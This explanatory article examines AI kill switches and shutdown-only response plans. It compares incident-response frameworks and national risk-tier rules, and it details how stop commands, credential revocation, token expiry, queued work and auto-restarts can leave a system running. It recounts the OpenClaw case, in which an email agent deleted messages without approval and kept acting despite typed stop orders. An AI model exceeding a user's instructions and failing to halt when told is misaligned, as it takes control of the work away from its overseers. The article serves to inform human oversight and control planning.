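# Kill switches for low-risk AI systems: what a shutdown-only response plan can and cannot guarantee

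## What is a kill switch, and what does a shutdown-only plan contain?

An AI kill switch is a control that stops an AI system from acting. A person or an automatic rule can trigger it. A shutdown-only plan is one whose only prepared step is to switch the system off if it misbehaves. Many organisations that run a modest AI system, such as a website chatbot or an email assistant, have made no other preparation for trouble.

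Suppose a town library has a chatbot on its website and a response plan with one instruction, which is to turn the chatbot off. One morning a visitor complains that the chatbot gave Sunday opening hours, although the library has not opened on a Sunday for years. The librarian types in the same question, gets the same wrong answer, checks the plan and turns the chatbot off in the website's settings. Nobody else will get the wrong answer from it that day. But the librarian does not know how long the chatbot had been giving that answer, how many people read it, what caused it, or what would have to change before the chatbot could be turned back on.

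The library is an invented example. Its chatbot answers questions about opening hours, membership and events from the library's public web pages. It cannot do anything else, such as see borrowers' accounts, book a room or send a message. The library is the operator, the organisation that runs the system. A software company, the provider, supplies the underlying model.

A second invented example is a small office with an AI assistant that can read, send and delete email in a shared mailbox. It works through the inbox day and night without asking anyone first. The two systems could run on the same model, but they differ in reach, which is everything a system can change or influence through its permissions, connections and users, whatever its stated purpose. Even the chatbot has some reach, because people act on what they read and may arrive on a Sunday to find the door locked.

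### Stopping, pausing, restricting, rolling back, withdrawing

People use "kill switch" loosely. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, describes it as a mechanism that could rapidly interrupt an AI system's operation or restrict the activities behind an incident. This definition covers both full and partial stops. An operator does better to distinguish the two, because they leave different things running.

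A pause is a stop that the operator intends to be temporary. The operator may use the same tick box, but also decides when, or on what condition, the system will come back. Restricting functions keeps the system running but limits what it can do. For example, the office could withdraw the assistant's permission to send and delete but let it keep reading and sorting. The library has much less to restrict, though it might block questions about opening hours and leave the rest.

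A rollback returns software or data to an earlier state, such as last month's version of the chatbot's instructions. Stopping a system and rolling it back are easy to confuse because an operator may do both within a few minutes. But stopping a system does not fix its fault, and the system may keep running after a rollback. In a permanent withdrawal, the operator removes the chatbot, cancels the contract and revokes the system's access.

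The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, lists most of these measures separately: slowing a system down, disabling or restricting a capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. It does not define the difference between suspending and shutting down. The sponsors had the developers of the most powerful systems in mind, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. A town library falls far below these thresholds, but its provider might meet them. A provider under a shutdown order would have to notify the operators who depend on it, as far as practicable.

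### The emergency stop in industry

AI kill switches follow an industrial model. Feldgoise and colleagues point to refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. On machines, the familiar form is an emergency stop button. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop, that the function always be available and override every other operation, and that the machine stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it. The reset must not itself restart the machine.

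Some stops do not need a person to trigger them. European Union machinery rules require remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically if the driver loses control, a safety-related part develops a fault, or an expected confirming signal does not arrive in time.

ISO requires that an emergency stop not substitute for other safeguards, a condition that is easy to overlook when the idea is applied to software. ISO (1996) had already described the emergency stop as a backup measure for use in case of failure. A saw, for example, has a guard over the blade, and the stop button is there in case the guard is not enough. In a shutdown-only plan, the backup is the whole response. Whether that matters depends on what else protects people. The library chatbot's lack of permissions serves as a partial safeguard, but the office assistant is free to send and delete and has no other safeguard.

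ISO also requires a design in which the person at the button need not think about the effects of pressing it. This is possible because the designers have already worked out how the machine can stop without creating a new hazard, through a fixed sequence if necessary. The librarian needs little such planning to switch off the chatbot without hesitation, because it only answers questions and little follows from stopping it. Someone about to stop the office assistant halfway through the morning's mail might reasonably hesitate. ISO exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and an operator could usefully check whether shutting down an AI system would reduce the risk before relying on its off switch.

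### Five phases and one prepared action

Organisations that plan for computer incidents have long had a fuller scheme to work from. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2012, divides the work into four phases and treats containment, eradication and recovery as one of them. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies that adapts the guide to AI, separates containment from the other two and so has five. Set beside that template, a shutdown-only plan looks like this:

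| Phase | What a full plan prepares | What a shutdown-only plan prepares |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A response team, printed contact details, a rehearsal at least once a year, an alternative for critical systems | Nothing beyond the instruction itself |
| Detection and analysis | Ways for staff, suppliers and the public to report trouble; criteria for what counts as an incident; a severity level; records from the first suspicion | Nothing |
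| Containment | A choice of ways to limit the damage, criteria for choosing, preservation of evidence | Switching the system off |
| Eradication and recovery | A search for the root cause, a remedy, tests before the system returns | Nothing |
| Post-incident review | A written account, lessons for staff, follow-up actions with due dates | Nothing |

The boundaries between response phases are unclear. San José's template puts the instruction to pause affected systems under eradication and recovery, alongside the search for the cause, rather than under containment, where readers would expect it.

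Shutting down a system is only one way to contain an incident. NIST lists it alongside disconnecting the system from the network and disabling certain functions. The choice should depend on the potential damage, the need to preserve evidence, whether the service has to stay available, the time and resources the measure takes, how fully it contains the incident, and how long it is meant to last. NIST's examples of duration range from an emergency workaround to be removed in four hours to a permanent solution. A shutdown-only plan chooses shutdown in advance for every incident.

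The simplicity of a shutdown-only plan has some merit. NIST notes that containment decisions are much easier when an organisation has settled its strategy beforehand, and a librarian with a one-line instruction will probably act sooner than one with a matrix to fill in. But NIST also describes containment as partly a way to gain time for working out a remedy. Under a shutdown-only plan, the operator gains that time but has not prepared any way to use it.

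NIST has since replaced the 2012 guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which organises the work under six functions. Govern, identify and protect cover ongoing risk management, while detect, respond and recover cover the incident itself. Organisations apply lessons to all six functions as they arise, instead of waiting for a review at the end. NIST made the change because incidents used to be relatively rare, narrow and usually over in a day or two, but are now frequent and often take weeks or months to recover from.

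This changes very little for a shutdown-only plan. Containment is now part of the respond function, and switching a system off is still one way to contain an incident. Nelson and colleagues also let organisations use whichever model suits them, and expect larger and more technology-dependent ones to benefit most from emphasising continuous improvement. A library with a single chatbot has more in common with the conditions of 2012, so the five phases are probably still the easier model for it to use.

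Scope is a bigger problem for such an operator than the number of phases. The revision addresses only cybersecurity incidents, which are roughly threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, and breaches of law or security policy. If a chatbot makes up a Sunday opening and no attacker is involved, the error most likely falls outside that definition. San José's definition covers the error because it counts false information as an incident even if the harm is minor and easily remedied. The template's example of a low-risk incident is a generally accurate system that has begun to give occasional wrong recommendations, though "low-risk" there describes the incident and not the system's risk tier. An operator that relies on its cybersecurity plan to cover the chatbot may therefore find that nobody is responsible for wrong answers.

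### What the plan depends on

A shutdown-only plan contains the instruction "turn it off" but does not provide for the conditions needed to follow it. Someone must already know that something is wrong, be allowed to act, have a control that works, and be able to do without the system for a while.

NIST wrote in 2012 that for many organisations the hardest step was accurately detecting and assessing possible incidents. Chatbot users may also miss a wrong answer, since they asked because they did not know the right one. Staff may not be watching either. ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, governance and security, and only 36% said that humans in their organisation approve most AI-generated actions before they happen. Another 26% said that humans review selected decisions afterwards, 11% said that humans step in only when something alerts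 them, and 20% did not know how the oversight worked.

Someone must also have the authority to order a shutdown. Nelson and colleagues recommend that an incident response policy state which roles can disconnect or shut down technology. Norton (2026), in *The AI incident response plan most organisations still don't have*, similarly says that an organisation must know at once who owns the risk, who has authority to intervene, and how to isolate the system or shut it down. In ISACA's poll, 20% of respondents did not know who would bear responsibility if an AI system caused harm, and the largest group, 28%, named the board or executives. Responsibility for harm is not quite the same as authority to use the switch, but an organisation that has not assigned one may not have assigned the other. The person with authority may also be unavailable, so NIST suggests waiting a short time, perhaps 15 minutes,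 then going to the next level of management, and continuing until someone responds.

The control also has to work, and few organisations seem to have checked. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 56% of respondents did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding one. Only 12% reported a process that was both documented and regularly tested. These are individuals' estimates, and an auditor who answers "don't know" may have a colleague in operations who does. Still, the respondents work close to the question, and a town library is unlikely to employ anyone like them. Small operators also may not control the switch themselves. An operator can apply a stop at several levels, from its own website's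 settings to the provider's service, and Feldgoise and colleagues point out that whoever has technical control at a given level need not be the technology's developer or owner. If an outside contractor manages the library's website, following the librarian's one-line instruction means phoning the contractor.

Finally, the system's work has to be able to wait. San José's template makes managers responsible for an alternative or backup whenever an incident compromises a critical system that relies on AI. This is called a fallback, a prepared way of doing the system's work while it is off. The library can manage without one for some time, since visitors can telephone or read the opening hours on the same website. The office would have more difficulty, because email keeps arriving while the assistant is off, and staff who have left the inbox to it for months may have no routine for sorting the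 mail themselves.

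## Which AI systems count as low-risk, and what must their operators prepare?

A low-risk system is one that its operator, or a rule, places in the lowest tiers of expected harm. Regulators have no common test and look at different features of a system, so the same chatbot could land in a low tier under one rule and a middle tier under another. The duties also differ, particularly on whether the system must have an off switch and whether anyone must prepare to do without the system. Both points matter to an operator with a shutdown-only plan.

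Few of these rules would bind a town library, but they are still worth its attention. Their drafters had to decide in advance which systems need more than an off switch, and the library has to make the same decision.

### How the rules sort systems

Canada's federal government sorts systems by the effects of the decisions they help make. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal systems that make or support administrative decisions, which affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The April 2023 version has four impact levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact on matters such as rights, health and economic interests, and their effects are often reversible and brief. Level II effects are likely to be reversible and short-term. Level III effects can be difficult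 to reverse and are ongoing, and Level IV effects are often irreversible and perpetual.

This scale helps judge whether an off switch is enough, since brief and reversible effects should leave little harm once a system stops. But someone may still have to reverse those effects. If a system wrongly refuses someone a permit, an official may be able to correct the mistake in minutes, but until then the refusal stands even if the system has been shut down.

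Departments find a system's level by filling in a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. A risk score of up to 25% of the maximum gives Level I, and a score of 26% to 50% gives Level II. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. A system with 49 risk points would score 29%, which is Level II, but the deduction would bring it just under 25% and into Level I.

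Adding up points also lets a mild result in one area offset a severe one in another. A system that scored the maximum 52 points on the impact questions and none elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II. Such a system is unlikely, since severe effects would normally come with points for data or design. A more ordinary problem is that the Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so a department that knows little about its system may get a lower level than one that has looked into it.

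India's central bank has drafted a rule against this kind of offsetting. The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) would have banks and other financial institutions tier their models by materiality (roughly, how much a model matters to the business and its customers) and complexity (how hard it is to understand and oversee). For AI models, they would also consider how much they rely on the model's output and how much autonomy they give the model. No factor may offset or dilute another. The Reserve Bank gives the example of a highly material but simple model, whose simplicity should not lower its tier disproportionately.

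Autonomy would distinguish the library's chatbot from the office's email assistant. Even if the two were equally complex, only the assistant acts without approval. Reliance is harder to notice because it can grow without any change to the software. An office that checked every message in the first month and none in the sixth has come to rely on the assistant far more.

The Indian text was still a draft in August 2026. The Reserve Bank released it on 24 June, and *RBI issues draft ‘Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management’* (2026) invited comments until 24 July. Its definition of a model includes even a spreadsheet a lender uses to set interest rates. It would apply to banks ranging from the largest commercial ones to local co-operatives, and would cover a small bank's customer chatbot.

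The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by intended purpose. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the Act as amended in July 2026. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU product law. It is also high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as recruitment. Unless it profiles people, a listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A provider that claims this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

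The European Commission must also consider reversibility, but at an earlier stage, when it decides whether to add a use to the list. It must consider how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, and it may not treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. The Commission does this once for each kind of use, whereas Canadian departments do it for each system, so an individual operator in Europe may never need to assess reversibility.

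In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would set its scope by size, with thresholds for revenue and computing power that exclude ordinary operators. These thresholds do not depend on the harm a particular deployment might do. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size and has no fixed risk tiers. Each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate.

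### Who must be able to stop a system

The rules combine stopping and continuity in different ways:

| Rule | Stopping | Continuity | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2023 directive | No off switch required at any level | Nothing at the lowest levels, continuity plans above them | Binding on federal departments; amended in June 2025 |
| Reserve Bank of India, draft guidance | Ways to override, suspend or deactivate AI models, including a kill switch | Fallbacks, as part of the institution's continuity plan | Draft of June 2026 |
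| EU AI Act | A stop button or similar procedure for high-risk systems | Backup plans optional, for high-risk systems | Stop duty applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| NIST framework, Manage 2.4 | Ways to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system | No separate requirement | Voluntary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ways to slow, restrict, suspend or shut down a system | Moving dependent work to a backup or earlier version | Bill in Congress, for the largest developers |

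The European duty falls on the provider of a high-risk system. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the provider must supply it in a form that lets the person overseeing it interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and halt it in a safe state. The mention of a safe state recalls the industrial emergency stop. The provider can build in the control or specify measures for the operator (the "deployer" in the Act) to put in place.

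The same article also requires that the person in charge be able to monitor the system well enough to detect anomalies, stay alert to the risk of trusting its output too readily, and disregard or reverse a particular result. A provider that supplied only an off switch would therefore meet just one part of the duty. All of these requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so the control on a modest high-risk system may be simple.

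None of these high-risk duties applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the main high-risk duties would have started. Leaseurope, a leasing industry body, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The European Commission explains that the duties for systems already on the market depend on the category of system and on whether it is significantly modified. A high-risk system bought today may therefore lack a stop function, so operators should ask about one before signing.

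The Reserve Bank of India goes further for the institutions it regulates. In its draft, it asks for "override, suspension, or deactivation mechanisms, including kill-switch arrangements" as part of human oversight, and exempts no tier of AI model. A low-tier model could presumably have a simpler arrangement, because institutions are to use the tier to guide their controls. But a bank with only an off switch would fall well short of the draft, even for its least important model. The Reserve Bank also wants people to review the model's outputs periodically for anomalies, and wants the staff who oversee a model to know enough to challenge it. Institutions would allow for those staff becoming tired of making decisions or too trusting of the output, and would review their record of overrides, incidents and near misses.

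Under Manage 2.4 of NIST's framework, an organisation should have mechanisms, and should have assigned responsibilities that people understand, for superseding, disengaging or deactivating AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. The library's chatbot is inconsistent with its intended use when it invents Sunday opening hours. Whether the library meets the recommendation depends mostly on how it has assigned responsibilities. It has a mechanism, a tick box in the website's settings, but its one-line plan does not name who may use it.

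The 2023 version of Canada's directive, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, does not require an off switch. At Levels III and IV, where the stakes are higher, an official must make the final decision, so a faulty recommendation takes effect only if the official accepts it. At Levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. These lowest levels therefore require neither a human decision-maker nor a way to stop the system. Departments can presumably switch off their own software, but the directive does not require them to find out how, or how quickly they could do it.

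### Who must prepare to do without a system

The Canadian directive is the clearest example of a rule that excuses low-risk systems from continuity planning. The 2023 version requires recovery strategies and continuity plans for the higher levels in case the system is unavailable, but its entry for the lowest is "None". The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) has a similar row, which requires contingency plans or backup systems. Both tables have four levels but only two entries in this row, so it is not entirely clear which levels "None" covers. The Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, a draft guide to an early form of the directive, lists "None" for Levels I and II and the planning requirement for Levels III and IV, in almost the same words as the 2021 table. "None" therefore very probably covers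 both lower levels.

This is lenient, because Level II includes systems with moderate effects on people's rights, health or finances. This directive, at least, would allow a department to switch off such a system without having planned who would handle the applications that kept arriving.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) then proposed removing the continuity requirement because it duplicated the government's security policy, and the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) leaves it out. The directive changed on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists greater consistency across its policies among the improvements but does not mention continuity. Section numbers in the October 2025 instructions for the Secretariat's questionnaire suggest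 that the requirement survived, because they leave room for three requirements in that part of the directive, as in 2023, whereas the proposal would have left two. A new requirement could have taken the third place, so a department should check the current table before relying on the exemption.

The practical difference may be small for federal departments. The officials argued that departments already had continuity duties under the security policy, and if they were right, "None" never meant that a department could go without a plan. But a library or small firm that borrowed the Canadian levels would copy the exemption without being subject to the security policy.

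Under the Reserve Bank of India's approach, institutions would include every model in their general continuity plans, although the tier may affect how much planning each one gets. They would consider what happens if a model is unavailable, underperforms or fails, and prepare a fallback such as manual work, a substitute or a backup. The kill-switch and fallback requirements depend on each other in practice, because using the switch makes the model unavailable, and staff with no other way to do the work will be slower to press it.

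The Reserve Bank also wants contracts for outside models to include continuity and exit arrangements, and wants institutions to consider the risk of depending on a few providers. These arrangements affect what an operator that rents its model can fall back on. A substitute from the same provider may not help if the fault lies with the provider.

European law is weaker on continuing the work after a shutdown than on the shutdown itself. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must be resilient to errors and faults, and providers may achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". The Act therefore permits a backup without requiring one. A high-risk system could meet the Act's stop requirement, halt safely and still leave its operator with no prepared way to do the work.

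### What the lowest tiers still require

Even at the bottom of these scales, operators and providers have some duties, and most of them cover things a shutdown-only plan leaves out. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, Canadian departments must test and monitor outcomes, consult their lawyers and tell people how to challenge a decision, whatever the system's impact level. Under the 2023 directive, Level I systems are exempt only from other requirements, such as peer review, staff training and continuity planning. Monitoring can help a department notice a fault, and the person whose permit was wrongly refused can use the challenge process to reopen the case after the system has been shut down.

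For systems outside the high-risk category, EU law mostly requires transparency. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video have a further transparency duty. Those whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The bans on certain practices and the rules on AI literacy began to apply earlier, according to the Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A visitor who knows that a chatbot supplied the Sunday opening hours might check them elsewhere, which would prevent some harm. But these duties would not help the librarian find the error or reach the people who had already read it.

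The Indian draft has a more useful provision for this purpose. The Reserve Bank of India would require institutions to warn customers about the limitations of any model that deals with them, and to let customers switch to a human on request. A bank that keeps staff available for those requests already has a partial fallback, though probably too few people to take every conversation at once. The institution's complaints process would also have to cover the model, so customers could report harm that its staff had missed.

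### When a tier goes out of date

A tier is usually a judgement about what a system is for, made at a particular time. The system's permissions, connections and users can all change afterwards. The AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, and this definition does not include an operator's own settings. Suppose the office first let its assistant sort messages, then send replies, and later delete messages. The assistant's purpose would still be to help with email, so it would stay outside the high-risk category, even though a fault could now destroy correspondence that nobody had copied.

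The tier might also rise without the assistant gaining any new permission. If the office asked the assistant to rank job applicants from their emails, it would be using the system for recruitment, which is on the Annex III list. Both results make sense if the aim is to protect people from certain uses of AI. But for an operator deciding whether an off switch is enough, the new permission to delete matters at least as much as the new use.

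These rules take into account that systems change. Canadian departments complete their questionnaire at the design stage and again before the system goes into service, then must review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* similarly calls for a new assessment after significant modifications. The Reserve Bank of India wants institutions to review every tier at least once a year, or sooner if a specified event occurs, and warns that a provider's updates may change how a model behaves. The AI Act also covers "substantial modification", but it measures the change against the formal assessment that a high-risk system had to pass. A low-risk system has had no such assessment, so the Act provides no baseline for measuring changes to it.

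Annual reviews and triggers depend on the people who apply them. Connecting an assistant to another service may take only a few seconds in a settings menu, and the person doing it may not see it as a change in scope. Low-tier systems may also get less attention. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV. This is a reasonable use of limited time, but a Level I system could gain new powers between reviews. Incident severity ratings, like those in San José's template, partly make up for this because staff assign them after seeing what happened, but by then some of the harm has occurred.

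Changes in who uses a system are harder still to catch, because the operator may have no part in them. If the town's tourist office linked to the library's chatbot from its busy website, many more people would read each wrong answer, even though the chatbot's settings, purpose and permissions had not changed. A yearly review might catch this if someone checked visitor numbers. An operator can make such a review easier by recording, next to the tier, the permissions, connections and approximate number of users it based the decision on.

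## How does a shutdown work, and what can escape it?

A record of a system's permissions, connections and users also shows where a stop command has to take effect. Suppose the manager of the small office decides to stop the email assistant. First, someone has to give the command through a control that works. The command then has to reach every running copy of the assistant, including any that a colleague started on a second computer. Each copy has to finish or abandon its in-flight actions, meaning those it has already sent or queued. Last, someone has to confirm that nothing is still acting on the mailbox.

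Shutting down the library's chatbot involves the same steps, but they happen so quickly that the librarian may not notice them. The tick box removes the chatbot from the website, there is only one copy, and the only work interrupted is the sentence it was writing. The librarian can confirm the shutdown by reloading the page, though a visitor who opened the page earlier might still have a working chat window, depending on how the provider built the software. The office has more to do, and its shutdown can fail at any step.

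### A typed order to stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, gave stop orders that failed at the first step. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on its owner's computer and can manage email, run programs and browse the internet. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life.

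Yue had tried the agent on a small test inbox for weeks before she pointed it at her real inbox, which was much larger. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". An agent can work with only a limited amount of text at once, including the conversation and the material it reads, and when the space runs out the software compresses the earlier text. This step, called compaction, loses detail, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Yue reported that compaction lost her instruction to wait. The agent then deleted and archived hundreds of messages.

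Willison (2026), a software developer, describes Yue's screenshots, which cover about three minutes. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she typed "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued issuing commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* includes messages in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

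The single word "stop" would apparently have worked. PC Gamer found it strange that Yue had not tried it, and raised the possibility that the story was not real. Yue called it a rookie mistake. The program's code at the time fits her account. OpenClaw recognised the command "/stop" and six stop words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt), but a word counted only if it was the whole message. None of Yue's three orders met that condition, so the software would have treated them as ordinary messages to the model.

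OpenClaw's developers extended the list within days. A code change, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, added phrases including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and allowed punctuation at the end. It still excluded "do not do that", but the release notes for the next version, from OpenClaw (2026), include that phrase. All three of Yue's orders should now work, but a user might still type a phrase that is not on the list, such as "leave my email alone".

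A kill switch takes away the system's ability to continue. Asking the model to stop is not a kill switch, because the request is only text that the model has to receive, interpret and follow. Yue's original instruction to wait was also a request, and it failed when the software compressed the conversation.

OpenClaw's *Steering queue* now distinguishes a plain-language request to stop from the actual stop command. By default, an ordinary message sent while the agent is working joins the task at the next break. An action that is already running normally finishes first. If the agent has launched several actions together, they all go ahead before the model receives the message. Under other settings, the message waits until the whole task is over. *Steering queue* warns that a plain-language request to stop does not confirm that the work has stopped. The stop command takes a separate path and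 reports what happened.

Besides ending the current task, that command clears follow-up messages waiting in the same conversation, stops any other agents that the first one started, and reports how many it stopped. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* advises ending background processes separately, by asking the agent to run a kill command, so this part of the shutdown again depends on a request to the model.

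Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. But even an ordinary email agent, which is not designed to evade anyone, can act too quickly for a stop order to halt it in time.

### Where an operator can apply the stop

Yue succeeded when she stopped using the chat and went to the computer instead. Feldgoise and colleagues, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), use the term "intervention levels" for the places where a shutdown can be applied, such as the chat or the computer. These levels range from chips and buildings to the software and communications that let an AI system act. Each has one or more "intervention owners", the people or organisations with the technical means to carry out a shutdown order there.

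A shutdown at any level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network's owner can block one address temporarily or cut the connections between many. A broad shutdown is more likely to stop whatever the operator was worried about, but it may also disrupt more of what was working properly.

Few town libraries will ever disconnect a data centre. An ordinary operator has a smaller set of places to choose from:

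| Where the stop applies | Who usually controls it | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Feature setting, such as the library's tick box | Whoever manages the website or app | Copies on other sites, chat windows already open |
| Model access, meaning the account or key through which the software reaches the model | The operator's account holder, and the provider | Queued messages, and scripts that do not need the model |
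| Credentials, meaning the system's permission to use a mailbox or database | The administrator of that mailbox or database | The agent itself, and its access until existing passes expire |
| Process, meaning the running program | Whoever administers the computer or hosting account | Copies elsewhere, and any tool that restarts the program |
| Network connection | The office's IT support or the hosting company | Work on local files, and copies outside that network |
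| Machine | Whoever can switch it off, in the room or through a cloud account | Copies on other machines, and work already handed to other services |

For the library, the feature setting is probably enough, because visitors can reach the chatbot only through the website. Cancelling the key to the model would also work, but visitors might then see a chat window that returns error messages.

The office has a harder choice. Ending the process is quick, but it stops only the copy on that computer. Withdrawing the assistant's credentials protects the mailbox from every copy that uses them, wherever it runs, though this can take longer to work. The manager would do well to use both, starting with the process if someone is near the computer. Disabling the whole mailbox would lock the staff out too.

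The right place also depends on what has gone wrong. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest asking where the incident is coming from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to contact them. If an outsider has copied the assistant's credentials and is using them from another country, switching off the office computer won't stop them. The manager has to cancel the credentials, and may need the name and phone number of whoever runs the mail system.

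Sometimes the owner of a level uses the switch without asking the operator. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an AI developer, to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. The company could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts. An office whose assistant depended on one of those models would have lost the assistant without choosing to shut it down.

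A small operator is probably more likely to have the opposite problem, where it wants to stop a system but only its provider can do so. TechTarget advises chief information officers to consider including shutdown controls in their contracts with AI vendors before any law requires them. A small office has little power to change a vendor's contract, but it can at least ask the vendor whom to call when it needs a shutdown.

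### Access that outlives the account

When software signs in to an online service, it typically receives an access token, a digital pass that it presents with each request. The service may accept the token until it expires, even if an administrator has since disabled the account. Microsoft says tokens from its identity service last one hour by default. Software normally renews its token automatically, but disabling the account prevents the renewal. Microsoft also says that Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, may take up to an hour to detect and respond to the deletion of a user's account.

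Microsoft has a faster method, continuous access evaluation, in which the identity service signals participating services to stop accepting an account's passes after events such as the account being disabled or its password being changed. Microsoft aims to do this in near real time but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes. Passes in these sessions can last up to 28 hours because the method relies on notification instead of a short expiry time.

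The delay therefore depends on what the administrator does and on which software is involved:

| What the administrator does | When access ends |
|---|---|
| Disables an account whose software uses ordinary access tokens | When the token expires, by default within an hour |
| Disables an account whose software supports the faster method | Almost at once, but sometimes after up to 15 minutes |
| Changes a group's membership or an access policy | After up to a day, or two hours for some policy changes |
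| Disables an account in an app that issues its own session tokens | When the session expires or the app ends it |

If the office manager removes the assistant from the group that may use the shared mailbox, rather than disabling its account, the assistant could keep its access until the next day. The manager could easily miss this because the two steps look much the same. Microsoft's remedy is to explicitly revoke the account's sessions as well. Microsoft can't directly control session tokens issued by another company's app, so the manager may also have to sign in to that app and end the session there.

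These delays mostly concern accounts that belong to people. An AI assistant may instead sign in as an application, with its own identity and permissions, which can extend to every mailbox in the organisation. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that an administrator can quickly revoke such an application's access by marking it as compromised, but only if its tokens carry the marker for continuous access evaluation. Otherwise, the wait is the usual 60 or 90 minutes. Microsoft protects its own apps this way, but other companies may not. An office manager is unlikely to inspect a token for the marker, but can ask the assistant's vendor how long access lasts after a revocation.

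Undoing the stop also takes time. If an administrator disables an account and immediately enables it again, Microsoft's email service typically takes another 35 to 40 minutes to recognise the change. A false alarm could therefore lose the office most of an hour of the assistant's work. That loss is small, but the person deciding on a shutdown should know about it.

### Queues, timers and restarts

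Work that the assistant has already handed to another system may continue after the assistant loses access. Suppose the assistant schedules a newsletter for 5 p.m. and the manager shuts the assistant down at 10 a.m. If the mail server holds the newsletter, it will still send it at 5 p.m. unless the manager finds the message and cancels it there.

A scheduled task may start the assistant again after someone has stopped it. OpenClaw can run scheduled jobs, but the description of its stop command covers only the current task, queued follow-ups and second agents, so a job set for seven the next morning would presumably still start.

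The stop command also covers only agents that the first agent started. If the office has separately connected another agent that books meetings from messages in the mailbox, stopping the email assistant leaves the booking agent running, and it may keep arranging meetings based on whatever the assistant last wrote.

Some software restarts itself. OpenClaw's *Gateway on macOS* describes an optional setting that keeps the agent's background program running after the user quits the app. If the program crashes, the app restarts it after one second, then after two, four and eight seconds if it keeps crashing, and gives up after five rapid failures. This is convenient when the crash is an accident, but for industrial emergency stops, ISO requires the machine to stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it. An operator should know which program restarts the agent and stop that program too.

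### Copies on users' devices

A system that runs on other people's phones and computers is harder to stop, because the shutdown order has to reach every device. In late 2024 Apple introduced a feature that used AI to summarize a phone's notifications. That December, a summary of BBC news alerts falsely told some readers that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The summary seemed to come from the BBC's app, and the BBC complained to Apple that month.

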